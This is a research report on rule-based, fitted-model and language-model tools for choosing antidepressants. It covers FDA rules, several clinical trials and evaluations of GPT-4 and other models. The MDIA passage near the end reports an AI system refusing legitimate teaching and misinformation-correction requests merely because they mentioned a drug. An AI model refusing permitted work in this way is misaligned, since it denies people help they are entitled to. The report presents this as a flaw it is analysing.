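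Doctors may not read the explanation when they are in a clinic. For the companion study, Jacobs, He and colleagues interviewed ten primary care clinicians about a prototype, redesigned it and showed the new version to eight, including four from the first group. In this study, the psychopharmacologists' rules did produce the drug recommendations. The clinicians stressed how little time they had with each patient, and primary care appointments in the United States average about 20 minutes. They wanted to decide once whether to trust the program, preferably after seeing a randomised trial, rather than judge each recommendation separately. One said the charts of contributing features felt "a little random".

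Clinicians were more interested in an explanation when the advice surprised them. If the program had recommended nortriptyline, a tricyclic, one clinician would have stopped to think and asked whether the patient had migraines or other pain that might justify it. More often, clinicians abandoned recommendations that conflicted with what they knew. This protects patients when a surprising recommendation is wrong, but it also leads doctors to reject surprising recommendations that are right. Clinicians would be less likely to look for an explanation if the program wrongly recommended a familiar drug.

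The redesigned prototype gave doctors a more practical way to check the rules by letting them add or remove patient features, such as fatigue or poor concentration, and see which drugs became favourable. The clinicians noticed that the program did not cover pregnancy or suicidal thoughts, which would affect their choice. A doctor can tell within seconds that the record lists insomnia the patient no longer has, but judging whether sedating drugs suit patients with insomnia is much harder, and nothing on the screen would answer that question.

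### The legal test of independent review

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software that advises on treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions, which appear in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's guidance. In outline, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors;
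2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional;
4. be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

A program applying the psychopharmacologists' rules could easily meet the first two conditions. Diagnoses and a single blood pressure reading count as medical information, but a continuous stream of readings would count as a pattern.

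Whether a program meets the third condition depends on how it presents its advice. The FDA says that software giving one specific treatment output or directive does not meet the condition. However, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. That policy would rarely cover antidepressants, because several are usually reasonable, so a list of options like the one in the experiment would be legally safer.

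Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that a version of the guidance issued on 6 January 2026 replaced the 2022 version. The Innolitics transcript is of a later version, issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies how the agency interprets the law.

The January revision changed where the FDA deals with automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the agency widened the exemption by removing automation bias and urgent decisions from its discussion of the third condition. But according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the agency now considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the approach to urgent decisions is the same overall. That seems right,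 because software must meet all four conditions to be exempt.

Urgency matters to the agency because a clinician in a hurry is more prone to automation bias and cannot review the basis for a recommendation. CITI Program, a training provider, summarises what the FDA recommends that software or its labelling include:

- the intended users and patients;
- the data the software needs;
- how its developers built and tested it, with its known limitations;
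- the patient-specific factors behind each result, including any missing or unusual data.

The Jacobs experiment gives reason to doubt that making a recommendation reviewable is enough. The feature-based explanation provided something close to the patient-specific factors on that list, and clinicians who saw it with wrong advice scored lowest. Nothing in the study suggests an emergency, so urgency does not explain the result. The legal test is whether the software is intended to allow a review, and a company can meet it through design and labelling even if few doctors do one.

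The clinicians also did not "rely primarily" on the advice in any ordinary sense, since they usually chose a different drug. Wrong recommendations still made their choices worse on average. The legal condition does not address the influence a recommendation can have on a doctor who reads it, considers it and decides independently.

But the experiment tested only part of what the FDA recommends. The clinicians did not see how well the supposed models had performed or for which patients they were unreliable, and the researchers deliberately prevented them from learning this by experience. The primary care clinicians wanted this information most. It might help doctors decide how much to trust a program, but they could not use it to identify which individual recommendations are wrong.

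Covington notes that the FDA has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Choosing an antidepressant is rarely urgent, so software for that purpose could qualify for the exemption. But a doctor with a 20-minute appointment may have no more time to review the reasons for its recommendation than an emergency department doctor would.

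## Antidepressant selection tools tested on patients

The Jacobs experiment could not measure patient outcomes because its clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Researchers have since tested three selection tools on real patients. The Antidepressant Advisor applies rules taken from guidelines. Aifred adds predictions from a model fitted to past patients, and PETRUSHKA combines such predictions with the patient's ranking of side effects.

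### The Antidepressant Advisor's rules

British general practitioners usually start with one of three SSRIs, fluoxetine, sertraline or citalopram. National guidelines list other drugs to try next but give no clear order. *Study protocol for the antidepressant advisor (ADeSS)* (Harrison, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes software that provides one. The software's rules come from the national guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the British Association for Psychopharmacology guidelines, and the Maudsley prescribing guidelines. EMIS, a supplier of GP record systems, built the rules into its software.

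The decision chart works as follows at each appointment:

1. The patient rates their symptoms every week in a phone app, and the GP enters the latest score.
2. The software reminds the GP of other treatments, such as psychological therapy and exercise.
3. It advises whether to keep or change the antidepressant, and which drug to change to.
4. The first change is to escitalopram or sertraline.

The later steps are probably mirtazapine and vortioxetine, since the trial excluded anyone who had already taken either. Unlike the Texas sequence, the chart never combines drugs, because NICE says GPs should not normally combine them without consulting a psychiatrist.

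Harrison and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the fourth step in their protocol. The same liver enzymes help break down several SSRIs, so a patient who did badly on citalopram may be more likely to do badly on escitalopram. The researchers kept the step because a meta-analysis favoured escitalopram and sertraline. That evidence was about average results, but the tool was for patients who had already tried at least two antidepressants.

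The protocol also cites the 2009 Texas trial as evidence that such software works, but it gives only the response rates from patients' own ratings. The software group did no better on the scale scored by the blinded rater.

### The feasibility trial of the Antidepressant Advisor

In *Antidepressant Advisor (ADeSS)*, Harrison, Carr and colleagues (2023) report a feasibility trial in south London, which tested whether a full trial would be practical. They planned for 86 patients but enrolled 18, seven at practices with the tool and 11 at practices without it. Ten of the 20 practices stopped replying soon after randomisation. The pandemic disrupted recruitment, and the entry criteria were too strict. At one practice, 67 patients were eligible, and dropping the requirement for a second antidepressant would have raised that to 334.

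GPs followed all of the tool's advice for four of the seven patients and none of it for the other three. They could not always follow it, because some patients refused a change of drug and some GPs had no recent symptom score to enter. Almost half of the patients never used the app, and only about half of those who did completed their weekly ratings. The three GPs who returned a questionnaire about the tool all "weakly" supported its wider use.

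The trial's results come from seven patients, too few to show whether the rules chose good drugs. At the end of the trial, patients' own scores on the QIDS averaged 10.3 with the tool and 14.6 without it. Adjusting for starting scores reduced the difference to 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 points better with the tool to 6.5 worse. On a scale scored by a blinded rater, the difference was 8.1 points in the tool's favour, with an interval from 19.3 better to 3.0 worse.

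The trial was small, but it revealed practical obstacles. Harrison and colleagues found that many patients stayed on a drug that was not helping, even when the software prompted a change. They concluded that the tool was unlikely to work if it relied on GPs alone, and suggested that pharmacists or prescribing nurses share the work.

### Aifred's rules and predictions

Aifred, made by a Montreal company of the same name, shows the clinician how a patient's scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, have changed. A decision tree coded from Canada's 2016 depression guidelines then gives treatment options and doses based on how severe the depression is, whether it has improved and what the patient already takes.

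On the page for choosing a drug, a neural network estimated the patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations, and listed the highest first. The developers trained it on 9,042 patients from 21 studies. Other treatments in the guidelines, such as mirtazapine alone, appeared without a percentage because there was too little data. The model tended to rank escitalopram first. It could not adjust its estimates after a treatment failed, so the clinician had only the rules to guide later choices.

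*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, by Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, reported a trial of the system in 2025. The researchers randomised 47 clinicians at nine psychiatric sites in Canada and the United States. Both groups received guideline training and their patients' questionnaire results, but only one had the software. Raters who did not know which group each patient was in scored patients on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, where a score below 11 counted as remission.

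| Outcome by the end of the study (up to 12 weeks) | Aifred (42 patients) | Comparison (19 patients) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 12 (28.6%) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Response (score at least halved) | 17 (40.5%) | 3 (15.8%) | 0.06 |
| Average improvement, in points | 12.0 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| Improvement per week, in points | 1.26 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The remission result depends heavily on the fact that no one in the comparison group reached remission. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of that group, or two of the 19 patients, to do so, partly because only 11% did in the Texas follow-up study. With two remissions instead of none, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.19.

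The trial ended early because the money ran out. Clinicians with the software had enrolled 53 patients and those without it 21, so the clinicians with the software may have been keener and treated their patients more attentively. The statistical test comparing remission rates assumed that patients' outcomes were independent, although some patients shared a clinician. Many of the paper's authors, including its lead author, worked for Aifred or owned shares in it.

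The trial cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the model, because every clinician with the software had both. The record of what they opened is weak evidence of how much each contributed.

| Visit | Clinicians who opened the rules | Clinicians who opened the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 47% | 0% |

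The developers intended the predictions for the first or second visit, so this is not a sign that clinicians rejected them. But it means that after the first prescription, the software's influence came almost entirely from the rules and symptom scores. A good first choice could still have helped patients for all 12 weeks. Testing this would require a third group of clinicians using the same software with the predictions switched off.

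### How PETRUSHKA ranks drugs

PETRUSHKA is a web tool from the University of Oxford that patient and doctor use together. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it predicts a patient's symptoms after eight weeks on a given drug:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

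The first part comes from the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine. The second comes from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants, and it can vary with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. The tool predicts the chances of stopping the drug and of each side effect in a similar way, except that the comparison between two drugs is the same for everyone.

This limits how personal the predictions are. A patient's fluoxetine score is the same whichever drug the tool is considering, so it cannot change which drug the tool predicts will work best. If one drug caused more nausea than another in the trials, the tool predicts more nausea with it for every patient. Much of the difference between two patients' lists therefore probably comes from the side effects they most want to avoid.

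The tool gives equal weight to improvement in symptoms, the chance of staying on the drug, and side effects. It then divides the side-effect weight among particular side effects according to the patient's answers. The invented values below run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in symptoms | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Staying on the drug | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding sexual side effects | 0.9 | 0.3 |
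| Avoiding weight gain | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total for a patient concerned only about sexual side effects | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Total for a patient concerned only about weight gain | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The first patient's total for drug A is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3. The predictions are the same for both patients, but the patients' different preferences reverse the ranking of the drugs.

The equal weights are an expert rule, because nobody fitted them to data. They may also count side effects twice, since side effects are a common reason for stopping a drug.

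The screen shows the three highest-ranked drugs with their predicted side effects, but shows a drug's name only after the patient and doctor have selected it. Before they choose, the doctor can exclude drugs because of the patient's medical history. The venlafaxine rule from the first section would apply here, but the doctor has to remember it.

Some of the team's choices depended on what data they could get. Ostinelli and colleagues left out nortriptyline and some other antidepressants because drug companies would not share their trial data. They also could not include emotional blunting, a side effect that matters to many patients.

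### The PETRUSHKA trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, JAMA, March 2026) reports a trial at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The team randomised 540 adults, 520 of whom proved eligible, to the tool or usual care. The main outcome was whether they stopped the prescribed antidepressant within eight weeks, for any reason.

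In the PETRUSHKA group, 41 of 241 patients (17%) stopped their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) under usual care. This is about one fewer patient stopping for every ten who used the tool. The adjusted relative risk was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Fewer patients in the PETRUSHKA group also stopped because of side effects (9%, compared with 16% under usual care).

In the PETRUSHKA trial, 83% of patients continued when the tool was used and 73% when it was not, so the tool made them about 14% more likely to continue. The trial's *End of Trial Report* (2026), a summary for the public, describes patients as "around 40% more likely to continue", but that figure is roughly the reduction in the risk of stopping.

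Accounts of the trial differ on whether depression improved, because the result depends on who rated it. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), patients knew which group they were in. They rated themselves on the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, while observers used the Hamilton scales. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports the blinded assessors' findings.

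| Measure | Rated by | 8 weeks | 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | Patients, who knew their group | No significant difference | 7.1 with the tool, 9.2 without |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | Patients, who knew their group | No significant difference | 4.6 with the tool, 5.8 without |
| Depression and anxiety (Hamilton scales) | Blinded assessors | No significant difference | No significant difference |

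The adjusted difference on the PHQ-9 at 24 weeks was 1.92 points (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 3.06). But only 129 patients in each group provided a score, so about half the scores were missing. If patients who did badly with the tool were more likely to drop out than those who did badly without it, the remaining scores would exaggerate its benefit. Cipriani and colleagues say that the missing data and the lack of a double-blind design limit the validity of the results.

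The best-supported finding is therefore that fewer patients stopped taking their first drug. Whether they became less depressed is less certain, although the blinded result does not prove that the groups were equal. The tool was shown to be effective mainly at keeping patients on treatment, which qualifies the University of Oxford's (2026) announcement that a mental health prediction tool had been "demonstrated as effective" for the first time.

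Even that finding may not be due to better predictions. Patients who help choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it, whichever drug it is. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledges that the trial cannot separate this effect from better matching of drugs to patients. Separating the two would need a much larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial trial that tests the predictions and the preference questions separately and together.

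The tool seemed to help only outside psychiatry. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that in primary care, 16% of patients stopped their antidepressant with the tool and 28% without it. Both Cipriani and Gregory Simon, who wrote JAMA's editorial, suggest that psychiatrists already know a wider range of drugs. But subtracting the primary care patients from the total leaves only 33 who saw psychiatrists. Five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it, which is too few patients to tell whether the tool helps psychiatrists.

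### Rules based on genes

Other rules set the dose by how quickly a patient's genes let the liver break a drug down. Saya, Chondros and colleagues (2023), in *The PRESIDE (PhaRmacogEnomicS In DEpression) Trial*, give a table covering ten antidepressants and two liver enzymes. For people with a slow form of the enzyme CYP2C19, it lowers the daily starting dose of escitalopram from 10 mg to 5 mg and of sertraline from 50 mg to 25 mg. For those with a fast form, it advises against escitalopram. A slow form of the other enzyme, CYP2D6, rules out venlafaxine. The trial sent Australian GPs either a report using these rules or an identical-looking one using ordinary guidelines, and neither GPs nor patients knew which they had. In a later conference abstract, Saya and colleagues report that, among 552 patients, those given the gene-based report did slightly worse. Their PHQ-9 scores fell by 3.45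 points, compared with 4.63 for the ordinary report (adjusted difference 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.75). *Genotype-Guided Antidepressant Prescribing for Patients With Depression* (Blake, Hines and colleagues, 2026), an American trial, compared gene-guided SSRI prescribing with usual care in 692 patients whose genes called for a change of drug or dose. It found no difference in symptoms at three months. More of the gene-guided patients were in remission at six months (48.3% against 39.4%), but this was a secondary outcome.

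### What the trials say about rules and fitted models

PETRUSHKA has the strongest results of the three tools, but the trials studied different patients, so this does not show that fitted models choose better than expert rules. Participants in ADeSS had to have tried at least two antidepressants, while PETRUSHKA excluded people for whom two had failed in the current episode. PETRUSHKA also excluded people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a substance use disorder, and some AID-ME patients had these conditions. Cipriani told HCPLive (2026) that applying predictions to people unlike those used to build the model is "the big challenge".

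The drugs patients received suggest that rules and models may often agree. Mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine made up 81% of prescriptions in the PETRUSHKA group, according to Psychiatric News, whereas sertraline alone made up 52% under usual care. The first three drugs also appear to be in the Antidepressant Advisor's chart, which its developers based on guidelines. A doctor who offered every patient these three drugs and discussed their side effects might have achieved much of the same benefit. In the study of treatment stability described in the first section, a fixed list of three drugs was almost as accurate as a fitted model.

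Fitted models have not always succeeded either. Harrison and colleagues cite PReDicT, a primary care trial of an algorithm that predicted whether a patient's antidepressant was working. The trial found no significant difference in depressive symptoms compared with usual care, and GPs often did not act on the algorithm's prompts.

Patient preferences could also improve expert rules by supplying some of the weights that the rules in the Jacobs experiment lacked. This works for choosing between weight gain and sexual side effects, but a patient's preference should not decide whether a drug is safe for their heart.

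The two approaches are also becoming harder to distinguish. In *Precision medicine for depression*, Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted a decision tree to data from 1,307 American veterans who had not responded to an antidepressant after four weeks. A clinician could read the tree like an expert rule, although a statistical procedure chose its conditions. It estimates the chance of a response by week 12 from early improvement, physical health, post-traumatic stress disorder and whether genetic test results were available. The tree suggests who should change treatment, but not which drug to take, and nobody has yet tested it on other patients.

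No published trial appears to have randomised patients between expert rules and a fitted model for choosing antidepressants. One obstacle is the number of patients needed. If 25% of patients recovered with rules and 30% with a model, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas AID-ME analysed 61 in total. Developers also have more reason to show that their own product works better than usual care than to test whether a simpler version would do as well.

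Researchers could compare expert rules, a fitted model and a fixed list fairly by adapting the blinded design of the PRESIDE trial. Doctors would receive identical-looking lists of drugs from one of the three sources, and every patient would rank side effects in the same way. Neither doctors nor patients would know where a list came from, so extra attention or faith in the software would affect all three groups equally. Blinding matters because earlier trials of gene-based prescribing, in which doctors and patients knew the group assignments, found remission 46% more likely with testing, while PRESIDE found no benefit.

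## Language models given expert prescribing guidance

The tools in the previous section used coded rules or models fitted to patient records, but a large language model can take expert guidance as ordinary text. A developer puts a guideline passage into the prompt (the text the model receives), adds a description of the patient and asks the model to choose a drug. Nobody has to turn the passage into conditions and codes. Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital who had worked on the 2019 experiment with 220 clinicians, tested this approach with colleagues in 2024 and 2025, after testing a model without guidance.

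### GPT-4 without guidance in 2023

In April 2023 Perlis gave GPT-4 ten patient descriptions created for the 2019 experiment. Each patient had depression that a first drug had not relieved. GPT-4 rated every antidepressant on a list as a best, good, less good or bad choice. Perlis ran each case five times, for a total of 50 responses.

In 38 of the 50 cases (76%), the drugs GPT-4 rated best included at least one that the experts considered optimal. In 24 (48%), the drugs it rated best or good included at least one that the experts considered poor or contraindicated. Perlis compares the 76% with the 36% of cases in which clinicians had chosen an optimal drug, but GPT-4 had an easier test because it could rate several drugs as best and needed only one match, while each clinician picked a single drug.

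Across repeated runs, GPT-4 was more consistent in finding good drugs than in avoiding poor ones. For nine of the ten patients, it found an optimal drug either in every run or in none. For six, it included a poor drug among its good choices in some runs but not others. Small random changes to the patients' ages and other medications may explain part of this variation. A developer who tested each patient only once could still have missed many of the errors.

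GPT-4 gave reasons that matched prescribers' usual rules, such as avoiding a drug that had already failed, but it applied them inconsistently. It identified weight gain as a side effect of some antidepressants, then often rated those drugs as good for obese patients. In one run it gave the risk of seizures as a reason for caution with bupropion, yet still listed the drug as a good option for a patient with a history of seizures. It also reported drug interactions that do not exist, such as one between SSRIs and the antibiotic amoxicillin.

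Perlis declared financial ties to several companies, including consulting fees from Belle Artificial Intelligence and shares in it, though the paper urges "extreme caution" and does little to promote the technology. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 several times, so its error rate does not show how often current models err.

### Bipolar depression with a guideline in the prompt

In *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether guidance helps by running the same model with and without it. They used patterns from the records of two academic medical centres to generate descriptions of 50 fictional patients with bipolar disorder who were currently depressed. Each description gave the patient's other illnesses, current and past drugs, and history of the disorder.

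The prompt contained the task, the guidance and a description of the patient. For the guidance, the team used an excerpt on drug treatment of depression from the US Veterans Administration's 2023 bipolar guideline, without rewriting it as rules. Guideline Central's *Management of Bipolar Disorder* gives an idea of the wording: "We recommend quetiapine as monotherapy for acute bipolar depression", graded "Strong for". A programmer coding that sentence would have to decide what happens if the patient has already taken quetiapine without success. The team left such decisions to the model.

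The model, GPT-4 Turbo, returned a ranked list of five treatments. The researchers set it to vary its answers as little as possible and ran it 20 times for each patient, five times for each combination of sex (male or female) and race (Black or white). Three specialists, each with more than 20 years of practice, had listed the five best and five worst next treatments for every patient. The drug with the best average rank counted as optimal, and any drug that at least one specialist had listed among the five worst counted as poor.

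| | Model with guideline | Same model without it | 27 clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the optimal drug first | 50.8% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Ranked it in the top three | 84.4% | 72.4% | 49.0% |
| Ranked it in the top five | 94.9% | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| Listed at least one poor drug | 12.0% | 10.8% | 22% to 24% |

Giving the model the guideline doubled the share of its first choices that matched the experts' choices. Most of this gain came from reordering, because the model without the guideline already included the optimal drug among its five choices 91% of the time.

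Perlis and colleagues calculated a confidence interval of 47.7% to 53.9% for the 50.8% by treating the 1,000 answers as separate cases. But the answers came from only 50 patients, and repeated answers about the same patient are probably similar. Counting each patient once widens the interval to about 37% to 65%. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 27-point gap between the two versions of the model.

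The guideline did not make poor drugs less common. The difference between 12.0% and 10.8% was not significant (p = 0.4), although 32 answers contained two poor drugs without the guideline and none did with it. The paper still suggests that adding knowledge to the prompt lowers the risk of contraindicated advice, because GPT-4 had included bad drugs in 48% of responses in 2023. But the models, illnesses and tasks differed between the two studies. The 2024 study's own comparison is fairer and shows no such benefit, possibly because a guideline mostly describes what works for the average patient and mentions few of the individual facts that make a drug unsuitable. Since physicians often follow flawed advice from a language model, the rate of poor suggestions matters as much as the rate of best ones.

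The clinicians, mostly psychiatrists and psychiatric nurse practitioners, came from a continuing education programme. They were not given the excerpt to read with each case, so the study does not show whether a clinician who had it would do as well as the model.

The experts also agreed poorly with one another. Their kappa values ranged from 0.10 to 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement, while the model with the guideline reached 0.31 against their combined ranking. Experts who know the guidelines will tend to rank guideline drugs first, and so will a model given a guideline. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect only the experts' agreement with the guideline. The results were similar when the team excluded one expert who had helped develop guidelines, but the other two presumably knew the same literature.

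### Treatment-resistant depression with a small model

Perlis and Verhaak (2025) next studied depression that persists despite several treatments, where there is less evidence to guide the choice of the next drug. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computer without sending patient data elsewhere. They included a summary of published guidelines in the prompt. For each of 20 fictional patients, two expert psychopharmacologists ranked the five best next drugs and listed drugs that would be poor choices or contraindicated. The researchers varied the patients' gender and race, and collected 320 answers from the model.

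| Who chose | Matched the experts' best choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model with guideline synopsis | 114 of 320 (35.6%) | 30.6% to 41.0% |
| Community clinicians | 12 of 91 (13.2%) | 7.7% to 21.6% |
| Other expert psychopharmacologists | 9 of 140 (6.4%) | 3.4% to 11.8% |

In the last row, experts who had not helped to set the standard matched it no more often than community clinicians did, and their kappa was 0.03, almost exactly chance. It is more plausible that several drugs are defensible for such patients, and that the two panel members' favourites were only one reasonable answer, than that these experts prescribed badly. If so, the model's higher score shows that its choices matched the panel's preferences more often, which is weak evidence that they would help patients more.

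None of the model's answers included a drug that the panel considered poor or contraindicated. This is better than the result in the bipolar study, and it matters more than the match on first choices because experts usually find it easier to agree on what to avoid. But there were only 20 patients, and if each counts once, finding no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of around one in seven. The two experts may also have ruled out fewer drugs than the three in the bipolar study.

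Changing race and gender made no meaningful difference here. In the bipolar study, the model with the guideline ranked the optimal drug first for 53.2% of white men and 48.4% of Black women with otherwise identical descriptions. The difference was statistically significant, but Perlis and colleagues saw no obvious reason for the guideline text to cause bias and thought the difference might be due to chance. Developers have to test language models for such differences, which a program that runs coded rules would not produce as long as no rule mentions race or gender.

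### How reading guidance differs from running rules

If a patient's notes contain the sentence "ran out of blood pressure tablets in March, 172/104 today" but nobody has entered a diagnosis of hypertension, the venlafaxine rule from the first section would do nothing. A language model could read the sentence and connect it with guidance to be careful with venlafaxine. It could also find the reason for a prescription in a hospital letter, which would help automate STOPP A1. Where the guideline does not mention a patient's combination of illnesses, the model draws on its general training.

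However, the model isn't guaranteed to apply the guidance. If a hospital codes the rule "never bupropion after a seizure", the program excludes bupropion every time it finds a seizure in the record. GPT-4 mentioned the seizure risk but still recommended bupropion. A programmer can correct a faulty rule and rerun the case to confirm the fix, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt only makes the right answer more likely, and the developer has to run many cases to measure by how much.

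Language models also explain their choices differently from rule-based systems. MYCIN could show the rule it was using. Perlis and colleagues wrote a version of their prompt that asked the model to justify each drug. A doctor can check these reasons against the guideline, but the model generates them the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and they are not a record of the steps that put one drug above another.

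A hospital may not know when its model has changed. In *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of psychiatric advice from 41 models, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) could specify a dated version for only five. They accessed the others by a general name or version label, and the developers can update some of those models without notice. The audit also cites research in which a model's depression advice changed even though the model and prompt stayed the same. Stanford's HIV service also updates its rules automatically, but it publishes the changes. To detect changes, the user of a language model would have to rerun old cases, as MYCIN's team did.

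### Fixed rules that check the model's answer

A hybrid system is meant to keep the language model's flexibility while guaranteeing that its proposals are checked against fixed rules. The model reads the notes and the guidance and proposes drugs. A separate program then checks each proposal and can remove a drug, attach a warning or send the answer back. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes such a design, in which ordinary code supplies the patient's measurements, the model writes its answer, and a component called SafetyVerifier checks that answer against safety rules before the clinician sees it.

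This check works better for absolute prohibitions, such as venlafaxine with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, than for weaker objections like hypertension. It also depends on coded data. If the seizure appears only in a free-text letter, the fixed rule misses it unless the language model extracts it first, and the check is then only as reliable as that extraction. Nor can the check improve the choice among safe drugs. In the bipolar study, it might have removed some of the poor drugs, but it would have done little about the half of answers whose first choice differed from the experts'.

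*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) tested a language model combined with a structured drug knowledge base on a related task, checking prescriptions. The hybrid's F1 score, which combines the share of real problems a system finds with the share of its warnings that are right, was 13.4% better than that of traditional rule-based software. This suggests that adding a model can improve on rules alone, but the comparison does not measure how much rules improve a model's performance.

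*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which language models translated guideline recommendations into logical conditions. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then looked for recommendations that conflict in a patient with several illnesses. The system detected conflicts with an F1 of 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5, which received retrieved guideline text but had no solver. Newer models may narrow that gap. The translation step had an error rate of about 20%, which may be tolerable for finding conflicts that an expert will review but is far too high for rules that would veto prescriptions without human review.

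A check can also block legitimate requests. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that must compare each drug with the patient's condition before it writes a document. For example, if someone asks it to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea in a patient with a fever, it should refuse or add a warning, because loperamide is unsafe when an infection may be the cause. When the developers applied the check to every kind of request, the system's benchmark score fell by 13.8 percentage points. The system refused requests for teaching material and for corrections of medical misinformation just because they mentioned a drug, which is the same problem as with false interaction alerts. The test used only 50 samples, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

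### Whether guidance still helps newer models

Two studies from 2026 reached very different results. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four recent open models recommend treatment for 16 fictional patients with type 2 diabetes. The models' answers scored 13.6 points higher on a 100-point scale when the prompt included reference documents. Baek works for a company, Asclep Korea, and at New York University.

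The same four models also graded the answers, and their scores depended heavily on the grading instructions. With no marking scheme, average scores for the seven questions all fell between 74 and 78. With a scheme for each patient, based on American Diabetes Association standards and checked by three diabetes specialists, the averages ranged from 27 to 66, and the gap between answers with and without documents was 1.8 to 5.1 times as wide. A developer will therefore learn very little by asking a language model to judge another model's prescribing advice without telling it what a good answer contains.

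*PACE-RAG* (Huh, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict what the doctor prescribed, using clinic notes from 947 patients with Parkinson's disease at a Korean hospital. Giving a model retrieved guideline text barely improved the predictions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had an F1 of 50.0 out of 100 on its own and 50.6 with the text. Copying the patient's previous prescription scored 80.1. The best version of the researchers' method, which looked up how doctors had treated patients with similar symptoms, scored 80.8.

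The studies' results probably differ largely because they defined a correct answer differently. The diabetes scheme came from a published standard, so documents on treating diabetes were likely to help. The Parkinson's study scored models on agreement with one hospital's doctors, who usually continued the same drugs, and a guideline doesn't include what a particular patient already takes and tolerates. Neither measure shows whether the patient was better off. The Parkinson's result is also weak evidence about stronger models, since a larger one, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 78.1 without guideline text.

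### Real records and current models

Most of this research uses invented patients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 14 studies of clinical decision support, 13 of which used vignettes. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model looked for medication problems and proposed what to do about them, with no guidelines or drug reference to consult.

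A clinician experienced in medication safety then reviewed each patient. The model had flagged at least one problem in every patient the clinician thought had one, and in about 17% of the patients the clinician thought had none. It identified all the problems correctly and proposed the right response in only 46.9% of patients. The team deliberately chose many complex and high-risk cases, so these percentages do not apply to an ordinary GP surgery. The clinician assessed the model's list of problems without first making a separate one, which may have made the model look more sensitive than it was.

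Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures, and errors of context outnumbered errors of fact by six to one. The model was overconfident when the record was unclear, applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or misunderstood how care works in practice. A guideline in the prompt could correct errors of fact, but those were the minority. Coded rules also usually fail by applying standard advice too rigidly, so a fixed check would not solve that problem either. The team saw the same patterns in several other open models from 2025.

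The same paper describes a trial by Korom and colleagues at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a system based on the language model GPT-4o checked clinicians' decisions during visits. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the system made 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial covered primary care in general, so it cannot show whether the choice of drugs improved.

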